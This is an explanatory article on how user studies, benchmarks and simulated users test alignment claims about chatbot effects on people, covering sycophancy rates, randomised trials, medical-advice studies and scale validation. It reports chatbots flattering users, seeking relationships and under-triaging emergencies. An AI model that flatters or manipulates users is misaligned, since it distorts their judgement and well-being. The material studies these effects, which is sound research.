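# User studies as evidence about AI alignment: how people's responses to AI behaviour are measured

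## What is an alignment claim about people, and how is it tested?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with human intentions and values. An alignment claim is a statement that a particular system behaves as it should toward the people it affects, for instance that it is honest or does not manipulate them. Researchers check most such claims by examining the system alone, sending prompts to a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and scoring its replies. In a user study, participants use the system or read its output, and researchers record how they respond, including what they believe afterwards, what they decide, and how they feel a few weeks later. Universities, AI companies and at least one government institute now run such studies, some lasting a single conversation and others a month.

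### Claims about output and claims about responses

"This assistant seldom flatters its users" is a claim about a model's output. Researchers call unwarranted flattery or agreement sycophancy, and they can estimate its rate from transcripts. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier on roughly 38,000 conversations in which people had asked Anthropic's assistant Claude what to do in their personal lives. The classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. If the classifier is accurate, these rates are enough to test the claim without interviewing users.

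The claim that a model's users judge their own conduct more accurately is a claim about people's responses, and developers set themselves goals of this kind. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want people to come away from conversations "feeling better off". They accept reliance on the model only where the person "would endorse [it] on reflection".

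Transcripts alone cannot establish a claim about how AI behaviour affects people. A sycophancy rate of 9% is compatible with users who ignore the flattery and with users who leave a partner because a chatbot took their side. Researchers also need to know the counterfactual, which is what the same people would have thought and done without the conversation, or with a different one. Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts in its own analysis cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom users would have asked instead.

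Tests of model behaviour are often labelled as if they measured effects on people. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) scored ten models on 809 metrics across 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. But a language model played the user in every conversation, and another language model did the scoring. Human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, which is evidence that the judge scores transcripts competently, but not that the conversations would affect a person in any particular way. The paper calls for future evaluation to relate model behaviour to validated human outcomes.

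Company safety reports also include measures that sound as if they describe people but evaluate the model's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an "emotional reliance" score for users under 18, which measures how well the model's replies follow OpenAI's standards for that age group. OpenAI introduced a metric of that name in October 2025 and defined it as a check that the model does not produce content disallowed by its policies on unhealthy dependence. A model could therefore score perfectly even if its users became dependent on it.

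A test that includes people does not necessarily measure how AI affects them. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that most safety evaluations with human participants use them as outside judges, who label outputs as harmful or harmless. Their labels support claims only about the outputs, because nobody records how the outputs affected the judges.

### The chain from behaviour to well-being

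Anyone who claims that a well-behaved assistant is good for its users is assuming a chain with four links:

1. The model behaves in some way. It tells a user that he was unfair to his sister.
2. The user perceives this. He notices the criticism and takes it seriously.
3. The user decides something. He apologises.
4. The user fares better or worse as a result. The two of them are on speaking terms again.

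Any step in this chain can fail. He may read the criticism as a canned disclaimer, agree with it but do nothing, or apologise and make things worse. What people do with advice also depends on more than its content. *Tailored to you*, a 2026 study of personalised models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that an AI system had justified badly, and takes this as a sign that people do not follow AI advice blindly.

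A study may test one link in the chain or several. The sycophancy experiments that Stanford (2026) reported mainly tested perception and judgement. Users of agreeable chatbots became more convinced that they were in the right. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) covers later links as well. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited a representative British sample of 2,302 people for a trial of personal advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked participants about their well-being and intentions straight after a 20-minute conversation, then asked two weeks later whether they had followed the advice and how they were doing.

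Of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships with the model, 75% said they had followed its advice. Their well-being did not improve in the long run compared with that of people who had merely chatted casually. Had Luettgau and colleagues stopped at decisions, they would have had a striking finding about influence and no idea whether the influence did anyone any good. (Even the 75% is participants' own account of what they did, which is weaker than observing them do it.)

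Effects also tend to shrink at each link. If only some users notice a behaviour, only some of those act on it, and only some of those who act are better off, a large difference between two models can produce a very small difference in well-being. The effect on well-being is therefore the hardest to test, and it is usually the one people care about.

### What static tests miss

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for studying people. It covers "interaction harms" that develop over repeated use: inappropriate attachment to an AI system, social manipulation, and overreliance on the system for thinking. In one hypothetical example, a student talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply passes the standard safety tests, but the student's decisions and emotional dependencies drift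 in a worrying direction.

Ibrahim and colleagues make three criticisms of current evaluations. One is that the tests are static, scoring only a single answer to a single prompt. Such tests can miss small biases that compound over many exchanges and behaviours that appear only after several turns. They cite models that start to express humanlike desires only a few turns into a conversation.

The tests are also designed for a single "universal" user. Researchers or crowdworkers write the prompts, but real users differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind, and models adapt to these differences. For example, some models refuse dangerous requests more or less often depending on who seems to be asking.

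The remaining criticism concerns construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is named after. Classifying the text of a reply is enough to show that it contains illegal content, but not that it manipulated anyone, because a reply can contain manipulative language without influencing anybody's decision.

ImpactBench, which appeared a year later, helps show how much of this a developer can fix without recruiting participants. Its conversations run to six turns, and it tests matched teenage and adult personas. This partly answers the complaints about single prompts and the universal user, though six turns is still far short of several months. It does not address the construct-validity problem, which seems to be the one that cannot be fixed without human participants.

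Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once human experiments have linked a behaviour to an effect on people, an inexpensive test for the behaviour can replace the experiment, so not every model needs a new trial on every question. Tests of output would then depend on earlier user studies to show that the behaviour affects people. The paper supports its argument with examples but does not estimate how much harm static tests currently miss. Ibrahim and colleagues also acknowledge that controlled studies of individuals can overlook changes to institutions and professions.

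### Types of study

Researchers have six main ways of observing people's responses:

- In a vignette experiment, participants read a scenario or a ready-made AI reply and report what they think or would do. Everyone in a condition, meaning one of the versions under comparison, sees the same text.
- In a live-chat experiment, participants hold a real conversation with a model whose behaviour the researchers have set. Most last a single session.
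- A repeated-exposure trial keeps participants in their conditions for days or weeks, so that habits and attachments have time to form.
- A field experiment also assigns people to conditions by chance, but does so within their ordinary use of a system, for their own purposes.
- An A/B test is a company's randomised comparison of two product versions on its own users. It can be enormous, and the company chooses what to measure and whether to publish.
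- Analysis of usage logs looks at conversations that have already taken place. It captures natural behaviour at a scale no experiment matches, but nobody has assigned users to anything. In a study of conversations that might distort users' beliefs or actions, Anthropic accordingly measured only "disempowerment potential", because snapshots of conversations could not directly confirm harm.

### How an experiment supports a causal claim

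Suppose a team wants to know whether a frank assistant helps people judge their own conduct. It recruits 200 adults and randomly assigns 100 to a frank chatbot and 100 to a flattering one. Each participant tells the chatbot about a recent quarrel, then estimates their own share of the blame. The team scores each estimate from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches the judgment of independent readers who know both sides of the quarrel.

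Every participant has two possible scores: Y(1), the score they would get after the frank version, and Y(0), the score they would get after the flattering one. The effect on that person is Y(1) - Y(0). Nobody can observe it, since each person has only one of the two conversations. What the team can estimate is the average treatment effect,

E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over the population. Random assignment makes this possible. The two groups differ at the outset only by chance, so the flattered group's average is a fair stand-in for what the frank group would have scored under flattery.

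Suppose instead that users had picked their own version. The gap between the groups would then equal the average effect on those who picked frankness, plus a second term:

E[Y(0) | chose frank] - E[Y(0) | chose flattering].

This is the difference that would have existed anyway, and it could be large, because people who choose a frank assistant probably see themselves more accurately to begin with. Random assignment brings its expected value to zero, but only if the groups stay intact. For this reason, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app with students at several universities, kept everyone in the analysis regardless of how much they engaged with the app, which the paper calls an intent-to-treat approach. Dropping the students who lost interest would have meant comparing self-selected groups again.

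Suppose the invented frank group averages 61 points and the flattered group 56, with a standard deviation of 15 in each. The estimated effect is 5 points, or 5/15 = 0.33 standard deviations. This second figure is Cohen's d, which lets readers compare the effect with those measured on other scales. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 9.2 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a trivial benefit to a substantial one. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. The p-value is about 0.02, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions had the same effect.

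Effects on well-being are often small. In a month-long trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), models that sought a relationship with the user had an estimated effect of 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (interval -0.05 to 0.05). Participants who discussed emotional issues ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11, p = 0.033 after correction). The researchers had not randomised who discussed which topic, so this difference is weaker causal evidence than the estimate for relationship-seeking models.

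Detecting effects this small takes large samples. A simple two-group trial needs roughly 16/d² people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance threshold. That is about 150 per group for the invented effect, so the invented trial is somewhat too small, and about 4,400 per group for an effect of 0.06. Adjusting for each person's score before the trial, as the month-long study did, reduces the number of people needed.

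Measuring many outcomes makes false alarms more likely. If the team tests five unrelated outcomes and the assistant affects none of them, the chance that at least one falls below p = 0.05 is 1 - 0.95⁵, or 23%. The bluntest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Five tests give a threshold of 0.01, and the invented result no longer passes. Other methods limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. For social well-being in the student trial, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* gives p-values of 0.038 for loneliness, 0.030 for belonging and 0.070 for closeness to the university. None of these would pass the Bonferroni threshold for three tests, which is 0.017.

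In a preregistered study, the team publishes its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, so it cannot try several outcomes and present one that succeeded by chance as the original question. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming a single primary outcome in advance and using a threshold of p < 0.005 for novel causal claims, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues, who study whether models make people better at causing harm, would instead keep the threshold at 0.05 and correct leniently for multiple tests, because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm.

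Both positions seem right for their own purposes. A developer who advertises a benefit should have to rule out chance, while someone looking for harm should worry more about missing a real effect. Reporting exact p-values and confidence intervals lets readers apply either standard.

The guidelines also include a template for reporting a trial's finding, which specifies the population, the conditions, the estimate and its interval, the outcome and the period. For the invented trial, the completed template is: among 200 adults who described a recent quarrel, assignment to the frank chatbot instead of the flattering one raised the accuracy of self-blame by an estimated 5 points (95% interval 0.8 to 9.2) immediately after one conversation. The broader claim that honest AI makes people wiser would need much more evidence.

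## Can benchmarks or simulated users predict how people respond?

Recruiting participants takes time, and a company may want to test many versions of a model, so developers use two quicker substitutes. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions given to the model alone, and a simulated user is a language model told to act as a human user. Either could replace a user study if its results predicted what people do. One team's work on medical advice allows an unusually direct check, because the team tested the same models with a benchmark, with simulated users and with people.

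### The medical advice trial

In February 2026 Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, reported a preregistered trial of large language models (LLMs) with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants read up to two scenarios as though the symptoms were their own, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. They were randomly assigned to talk to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the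 National Health Service's.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

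Bean and colleagues searched the conversations and found that the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of them, depending on the model. So roughly 26 points of the gap arose because the models didn't mention a relevant condition, and at least 34 more arose between the model's reply and the participant's final answer.

The early loss seems to come mostly from what people left out. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, 16 participants gave only part of the necessary information in their first message, and just seven of those added symptoms later. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o sent that person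 to emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

The later loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

Some of the gap may be an artefact of the study's design. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed matched, so a model that listed more conditions than the participants' average of 1.33 had more chances to score. The participants were also role-playing, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that people reading a scenario do not feel the urgency and stress of their own symptoms. Neither point explains why people with a chatbot did worse than people with a search engine, who had the same task and the same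 scoring.

Bean and colleagues found that models' scores on a medical benchmark were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. They tested the models on 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

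The researchers simulated patients by instructing GPT-4o to play someone without medical knowledge, giving it a scenario and having it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their results were also a poor predictor of which scenarios people would find hard. If the prediction had been perfect, a scenario that was ten points easier for the simulated patients would have been ten points easier for people too, a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, and between -0.17 and -0.01 for conditions. The simulated patients also varied less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten of them chose the right action or none did.

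*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for what the exam questions leave out. A benchmark question has already put the patient's problem into words, and doing that is a large part of a doctor's job. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history alone agreed with the final one in 66 cases.

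### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now more than two years old. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

Later work suggests that an assistant's design matters as well as its knowledge. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned participants to five versions of a symptom-checking agent. The versions that asked follow-up questions to get more information were more accurate than the one that let users decide what to mention (p < 0.001). This fits the early loss in the 2024 trial and indicates that developers can reduce such losses.

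Models do not reliably ask for more information when they need it. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on medical dialogues that reveal a patient's information step by step. When the right move was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 33.5% of their replies, even with a prompt meant to help.

Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that 98 real patients at a Boston clinic talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment, and that its suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians supervising the same study never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients were better off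 than with a search engine or a questionnaire.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which used written cases rather than users, OpenAI's consumer health tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, across 960 responses. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failures to the exam-like format of the tests, so benchmarks can apparently underestimate a tool's performance as well as overestimate it.

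None of these studies repeats the comparison between a chatbot's users and people using their ordinary sources, so 34.5% is not a reliable estimate of the success rate of people who consult a current assistant. The finding that exam scores failed to predict users' results is more likely to hold for newer models, since a more knowledgeable model still depends on what its users tell it.

### Simulated customers

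Bean and colleagues used one simulator. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop while a language model plays the customer. The people played the customer instead, with the same instructions and the same agent.

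The researchers summarise the resemblance in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four of these compare behaviour: communication style, how much information users give at a time, how they seek clarification, and how they react to errors. Each behavioural measure uses the formula

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulator's value and H the human value. If people complained in 30% of conversations and a simulator in 10%, the score would be 2 × 10/40, or 50. The other two scores reflect whether the agent succeeds about as often with simulated customers as with people, and whether the two rate it alike.

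One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The widest gap was in communication style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4. Simulated customers were polite and cooperative, and they supplied all their details at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they changed their approach instead of objecting. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" because agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. The simulators also rated agents too generously, with GPT-5.1 overrating the agent by 18% of the scale overall.

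Stronger models were not consistently better at playing customers. Four models built to imitate users or write like humans scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general-purpose models. The human benchmark is a little artificial because the 451 people were also playing customers. Someone who had really lost a flight might differ from the simulators even more.

### PRISM-X: one experiment, run twice

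The index measures how closely a simulator resembles people, but a simulator that sounds nothing like a person could still correctly identify which model is better. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running the same experiment with people and with simulated copies of them.

The human experiment asked whether people prefer a model adapted to them personally. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries had rated AI replies and described themselves for a dataset called PRISM. Two years later 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back to compare four models without knowing which was which:

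- The generic model was Meta's Llama 3.1, in its small 8-billion-parameter version.
- The pooled model was the same one after further training, or fine-tuning, on the preferences of everyone in PRISM.
- The personalised model also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which it received along with that person's messages.
- The prompted model had a written description of the participant in its instructions.

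Preference fine-tuning works on pairs of replies to a prompt x, where a person preferred reply y₁ to reply y₂. Training adjusts the model π, starting from the original model π₀, to minimise

-log σ( β [ log π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x) - log π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how far the model may move from the original. In words, the preferred reply has to become more likely, relative to the original model, than the rejected one. Nothing in the formula asks why the person preferred it.

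Each participant wrote an opening message on a set theme, chose among the four replies, and then talked with all four models before ranking and rating them. They did this for four themes, one of which, emotional well-being, had not appeared in the training data. The personalised model won 31.8% of the opening choices, the pooled model 28.5%, the generic model 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%, against 25% by chance. After the full conversations, people rated the personalised model 5.8 points above the generic one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a varied group of people, and adapting to the individual added about 1.5 points. (The prompted model's poor result may not carry over to commercial assistants, since Kirk and colleagues used small models and simple prompts.)

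People preferred the fine-tuned models partly because they wrote longer replies. Each additional 100 characters in an opening reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. After controlling for length, the pooled model's advantage was considerably smaller, but the personalised model kept a significant lead over the generic one.

Fine-tuning also raised the models' sycophancy by 0.50, relationship-seeking by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46, on scales from 1 to 10 scored by another language model. People gave higher ratings to replies with more of any of these traits. Multiplying each increase by its association with ratings attributes about 2.2 points to specificity, 1.1 to sycophancy and 0.7 to relationship-seeking. This calculation is rough because nobody randomised the traits, but it suggests that people mainly rewarded concrete answers and, to a lesser extent, flattery. It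 doesn't show whether higher ratings are evidence that a model serves its users.

Participants surveyed afterwards were much more comfortable with personalisation based on preferences they had stated or ratings they had given (74.2 out of 100) than with personalisation inferred from their demographics, chat history or psychology (52.5).

### What the simulated participants got right and wrong

In the second run, GPT-4o simulated each participant, using that person's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and of how they wanted AI to behave. In one version, it ranked the four real conversations. In the other, it first held its own conversations with the four models, which is how developers normally use simulators.

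The simulated participants that held their own conversations ranked the four models in the same order as people did. Their estimates of how strongly people favoured each model had a correlation of 0.98 with the human estimates, although a high correlation is not hard to get with only four models. They also favoured long, specific and sycophantic replies, as people did.

The simulator predicted individuals' rankings of the four models poorly. Kirk and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 on average for random rankings and -1 when they are reversed. The share of the six model pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so random rankings agree on 50% of pairs on average. People's rankings agreed with their own ratings at 0.57, or about 79% of pairs. The simulator reached 0.22 (61% of pairs) when it was given the real conversations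 and 0.11 (56%) when it generated its own conversations.

Averages can come out right even so. A very weak signal becomes visible across 1,855 trials if the errors are unrelated to which model is being judged. Kirk and colleagues made sure of this in one important respect, by shuffling the order in which the models appeared. Simulated participants strongly favoured whichever model came first:

| Measure | People | Simulated participants |
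|---|---|---|
| Ranked the first-placed model best | 24.1% | 44.9% |
| Ranked the last-placed model best | 28.6% | 7.2% |
| Sycophancy of the user's messages (1–10) | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Relationship-seeking (1–10) | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Self-disclosure (1–10) | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Naturalness of the writing (1–10) | 7.28 | 2.27 |

In a fixed order, this bias would have swamped the real differences between the models.

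The topics also differed, with simulated participants bringing up remote work and universal basic income, and people bringing up abortion, immigration and the war between Israel and the Palestinians. The simulated conversations were far more alike than the human ones. This gap was largest for conversations about emotional well-being, where the human ones varied most.

The models under test reacted to this, and their replies scored 0.41 points higher on sycophancy with simulated participants than with real people. A model's next reply also tended to be more sycophantic after a person became more flattering, but less sycophantic after a simulated participant did. Simulated users are therefore a problem even for claims about model output. ImpactBench, which scored ten models entirely on simulated conversations, may have recorded behaviour that real users would not have drawn out.

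### Would a better simulator solve this?

GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues describe their method as relatively naive. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Huang took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs, and compared the user's actual next message with a simulated one.

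Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each, but it restated or reinterpreted the request in 21.2% of its messages after a challenge, against 3.5% after an endorsement. About half of these restatements were insistence in other words, and counting those as pushback narrows the gap with real users without closing it. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements. That difference is fairly close to the human one, but the model pushed back roughly twice as often overall. A simulator can therefore reproduce what changes a behaviour without matching how often it occurs, or the reverse.

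When simulating users, GPT-6 Luna mostly objected to false statements. Sometimes the assistant endorsed a mistaken belief and the simulator corrected it, even though it was supposed to be playing a user who held that belief. This makes it a poor test of sycophancy, which is dangerous when a user is confidently wrong and won't change their mind. Showing GPT-6 Luna examples of real users' reactions did not help. However, Huang's results depend on language models to label the messages, and nobody had randomised which users the assistant challenged.

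### When an experiment on simulated users is not an experiment

A simulated experiment has one apparent advantage over a human one: a researcher can give the same user to both versions of a system and simply subtract. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, explain why the subtraction can mislead:

1. The researcher describes a user in a few words, for example as a 30-year-old man. The description fits many different men.
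2. The simulated man talks to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses training in technical terms and the other speaks more generally.
3. To continue the conversation plausibly, the simulator fills in the missing details from everything in the text so far, including what the coach has said. Technical talk suggests a serious athlete, and general talk a less active man.
4. The simulator then rates the coach as that particular man would. The researcher is now comparing an athlete's rating of one coach with a non-athlete's rating of the other.

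Suppose athletes would rate either coach 6 out of 10 and other men would rate either coach 8, so the choice of coach has no effect on anyone's rating. If 80% of the simulated men are athletes when the coach is technical and 20% are when the coach is general, the average ratings are 6.4 and 7.6. The 1.2-point difference would look like an effect of the coach, but it comes from the different shares of athletes.

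Let L be the user attributes given in the description, X all the user's attributes, A the version of the system and Y the outcome. A trial with people averages Y over P(X | L), which is the same in both conditions because being assigned a coach doesn't change whether someone is an athlete. A simulated trial averages Y over P(X | A, L), which can change with the version. The simulator learned from text about a world where athletes seek out technical coaches, and it reproduces that association. This creates the same bias as letting users pick their own version of a chatbot, even though the researcher assigned the versions.

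Researchers can check for this with negative controls, questions whose answers the treatment could not possibly change. A conversation about a book cannot alter a person's race or citizenship. If simulated users report different ones after different conversations, the two conditions contain different people. Lin and colleagues measure the difference with the total variation distance,

½ Σ | P(Z | A = 1, L) - P(Z | A = 0, L) |,

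where Z is the answer to the control question and the sum runs over all possible answers. It is 0 if the conditions match and 1 if they have no answers in common. In the invented example, asking the men whether they were athletes before the conversation would give 0.6.

Lin and colleagues tried this on six models. In one setting, the simulated users read a leading statement before answering a political survey question. In two others, they discussed a book or a film with an assistant that either praised or criticised it. For most models, answers to the control questions shifted substantially with the treatment. In the film setting, the two smallest and oldest models shifted very little, perhaps because they are worse at inferring what kind of person would have such a conversation. If so, this problem could grow as simulators improve.

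The remedy is to specify more about the user. The researchers asked simulated users in both conditions about further attributes, picked one of the answers at random, and added it to the user description in both conditions. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then stabilised, which suggests that the original estimates were biased. Questions closely related to the topic helped most. Adding the usual persona details (region, income, education and marital status) at first made the mismatch worse for several models.

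This does not guarantee a valid result, because a badly chosen control question can miss the shift and some simulators barely responded to the added details. The experiments also had no human participants, so they do not show how far the estimates were from the truth.

In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 simulated conversations, such as salary negotiations, in which the AI's goals partly conflicted with the user's, and a parallel study with 290 people. In the simulations, the user's personality strongly influenced the outcomes. With people, the AI's attributes mattered much more, especially whether it revealed its reasoning. A company relying on the simulations might have underrated transparency. However, the comparison is uneven because the researchers could assign personalities only to simulated users. Just 25 of the 290 people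 scored low on agreeableness, so the human study had little chance of detecting that trait's effect.

### What simulated users are good for

The price of participants is a weaker argument for simulation than it may seem. At £12 an hour for 52 minutes, the 530 people in PRISM-X earned about £5,500 between them. But a developer cannot convene them again for every new version, and ImpactBench needed 48,540 conversations. Simulated users can also face each version with identical instructions, and researchers can give them rare combinations of traits that recruitment would seldom supply. (Exact repetition is harder than it sounds, since companies update their models, and Huang could not fix the versions of the simulators.)

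The best reason to use simulated users is that developers can test how a model replies to someone in a suicidal crisis without exposing anyone to a dangerous reply. If the model gives one, that proves it can fail in this way. Finding none, even in a thousand transcripts, is much weaker evidence that it will not, because simulated conversations about emotional well-being vary little. Developers also cannot tell from simulations how often the model would fail with real users.

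Simulation can also help researchers plan a human trial by identifying unclear questions or obviously worse versions, but it should not determine the trial's size. Cohen and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology experiments in which language models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but with effect sizes two to three times as large as in people. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, for example, takes about 180 people per group. If the simulation produced that figure and the true effect is a half to a third as large, the trial needs between 700 and 1,600 per group.

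PRISM-X gives some reason to trust a simulated ranking of broad preference between a few models, provided the order of presentation is random. Claims about how much an assistant changes people's decisions, or which people it affects, still need human participants. A team that wants to use a simulator for such a claim could first run a smaller human trial on the same question and compare the effects as well as the averages. It would have to repeat the check after changing simulators, even between models from the same company. On the same conversations, disagreement raised pushback noticeably more with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the simulator than with GPT-6 Luna.

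## Which human responses can be measured, and what does each show?

When a study tests an alignment claim on people, its outcome is the human response it records. The choice of outcome limits what the study can show. The table orders outcomes from those only loosely connected with users' welfare to the one that describes it most directly.

| Outcome | How researchers take it | Claim it can bear on |
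|---|---|---|
| Rating of the system | Participants score a reply or a conversation | People find the assistant honest, flattering or useful |
| Trust scale | Participants rate several statements about depending on the system | Users trust the assistant as much as it deserves |
| Stated intention | Participants say what they would do | People would accept the assistant in a given role |
| Change of belief | Participants answer the same question before and after | The assistant informs its users, or misleads them |
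| Reliance | Researchers compare decisions with the AI's advice | Users follow good advice and reject bad advice |
| Choice with money at stake | Participants gain or lose money by their decision | The assistant influences people even when following it could cost them |
| Task performance | Researchers score the finished work | People do better with the assistant than without it |
| Well-being scale | Participants report mood, loneliness or dependence, ideally more than once | The assistant leaves its users better off |

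### Ratings, and how to validate a scale

Ratings are easy to collect, and companies gather them in huge numbers through thumbs-up buttons. They show how an assistant comes across to users. But if researchers ask "How sycophantic was the chatbot?", each participant may understand the question differently. Psychologists therefore prefer a scale, a set of statements (called items) that participants rate one by one. Validating a scale means gathering evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure, which is called construct validity. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) validates a scale for flattery in conversations about personal and moral problems, which usually have no correct answer to compare the chatbot's replies with.

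The researchers used dictionary definitions and earlier work to write 30 items covering nine possible aspects of sycophancy. Each of 291 people read one conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on every item from 1 to 5. The researchers then cut the list to 16 items, tested those on another 291 people with different conversations, and kept eight.

The researchers used factor analysis, which finds items whose ratings rise and fall together, to see whether the items measured one quality or several. It produced three groups: uncritical agreement ("Supported A's viewpoint", where A is the user), obsequiousness ("Showed excessive flattery") and excitement ("Appeared excited to engage with A"). Such a grouping can be an accident of one sample, so they tested it on 295 new people. Three factors fitted the ratings much better than one. One measure of fit was slightly outside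 its conventional limit, apparently because two of the agreement items have nearly the same meaning.

The items should also be consistent with one another. The usual statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha. For k items with an average correlation r between them, its standardised form is

α = k r / (1 + (k - 1) r).

The eight items had an alpha of 0.86 in the second sample, which corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.43. Alpha also rises if a researcher adds items or asks the same question twice in different words, so a high value is weak evidence of validity. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), one part of a trust scale had an alpha of 0.94, but it included two heavily overlapping items, on whether the AI cares about people's well-being and whether it is concerned about their problems.

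Better evidence comes from chatbots whose behaviour the researchers have set. Rehani and colleagues used conversations with one chatbot instructed to flatter the user and another instructed to challenge them. The flattering chatbot scored 4.09 on the final scale and the challenging one scored 2.70, a difference of 2.32 standard deviations (1.57 in the third sample). People who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic (correlations of 0.32 and 0.24 in the two samples), but overall sycophancy had almost no relation to trust.

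That correlation is near zero because people trusted obsequious chatbots less (correlations of -0.26 and -0.34) and excited ones more (0.24 and 0.25). A developer who reported only the total could lower it by making a chatbot less enthusiastic, even if it still agreed with users just as much.

The scale also has a limitation that more validation of this kind would not remove. None of the items asks whether the chatbot's agreement was warranted. A chatbot that supports a user who is in the right will score higher than one that picks a fight with him. The raters were also reading other people's conversations, and someone whose own quarrel is under discussion may be slower to notice flattery. (Three language models applied the scale to 838 conversations and separated the two chatbots even more sharply than people did. This makes the scale cheap to use, though telling apart two deliberately extreme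 chatbots is an easy test.)

### Trust and stated intentions

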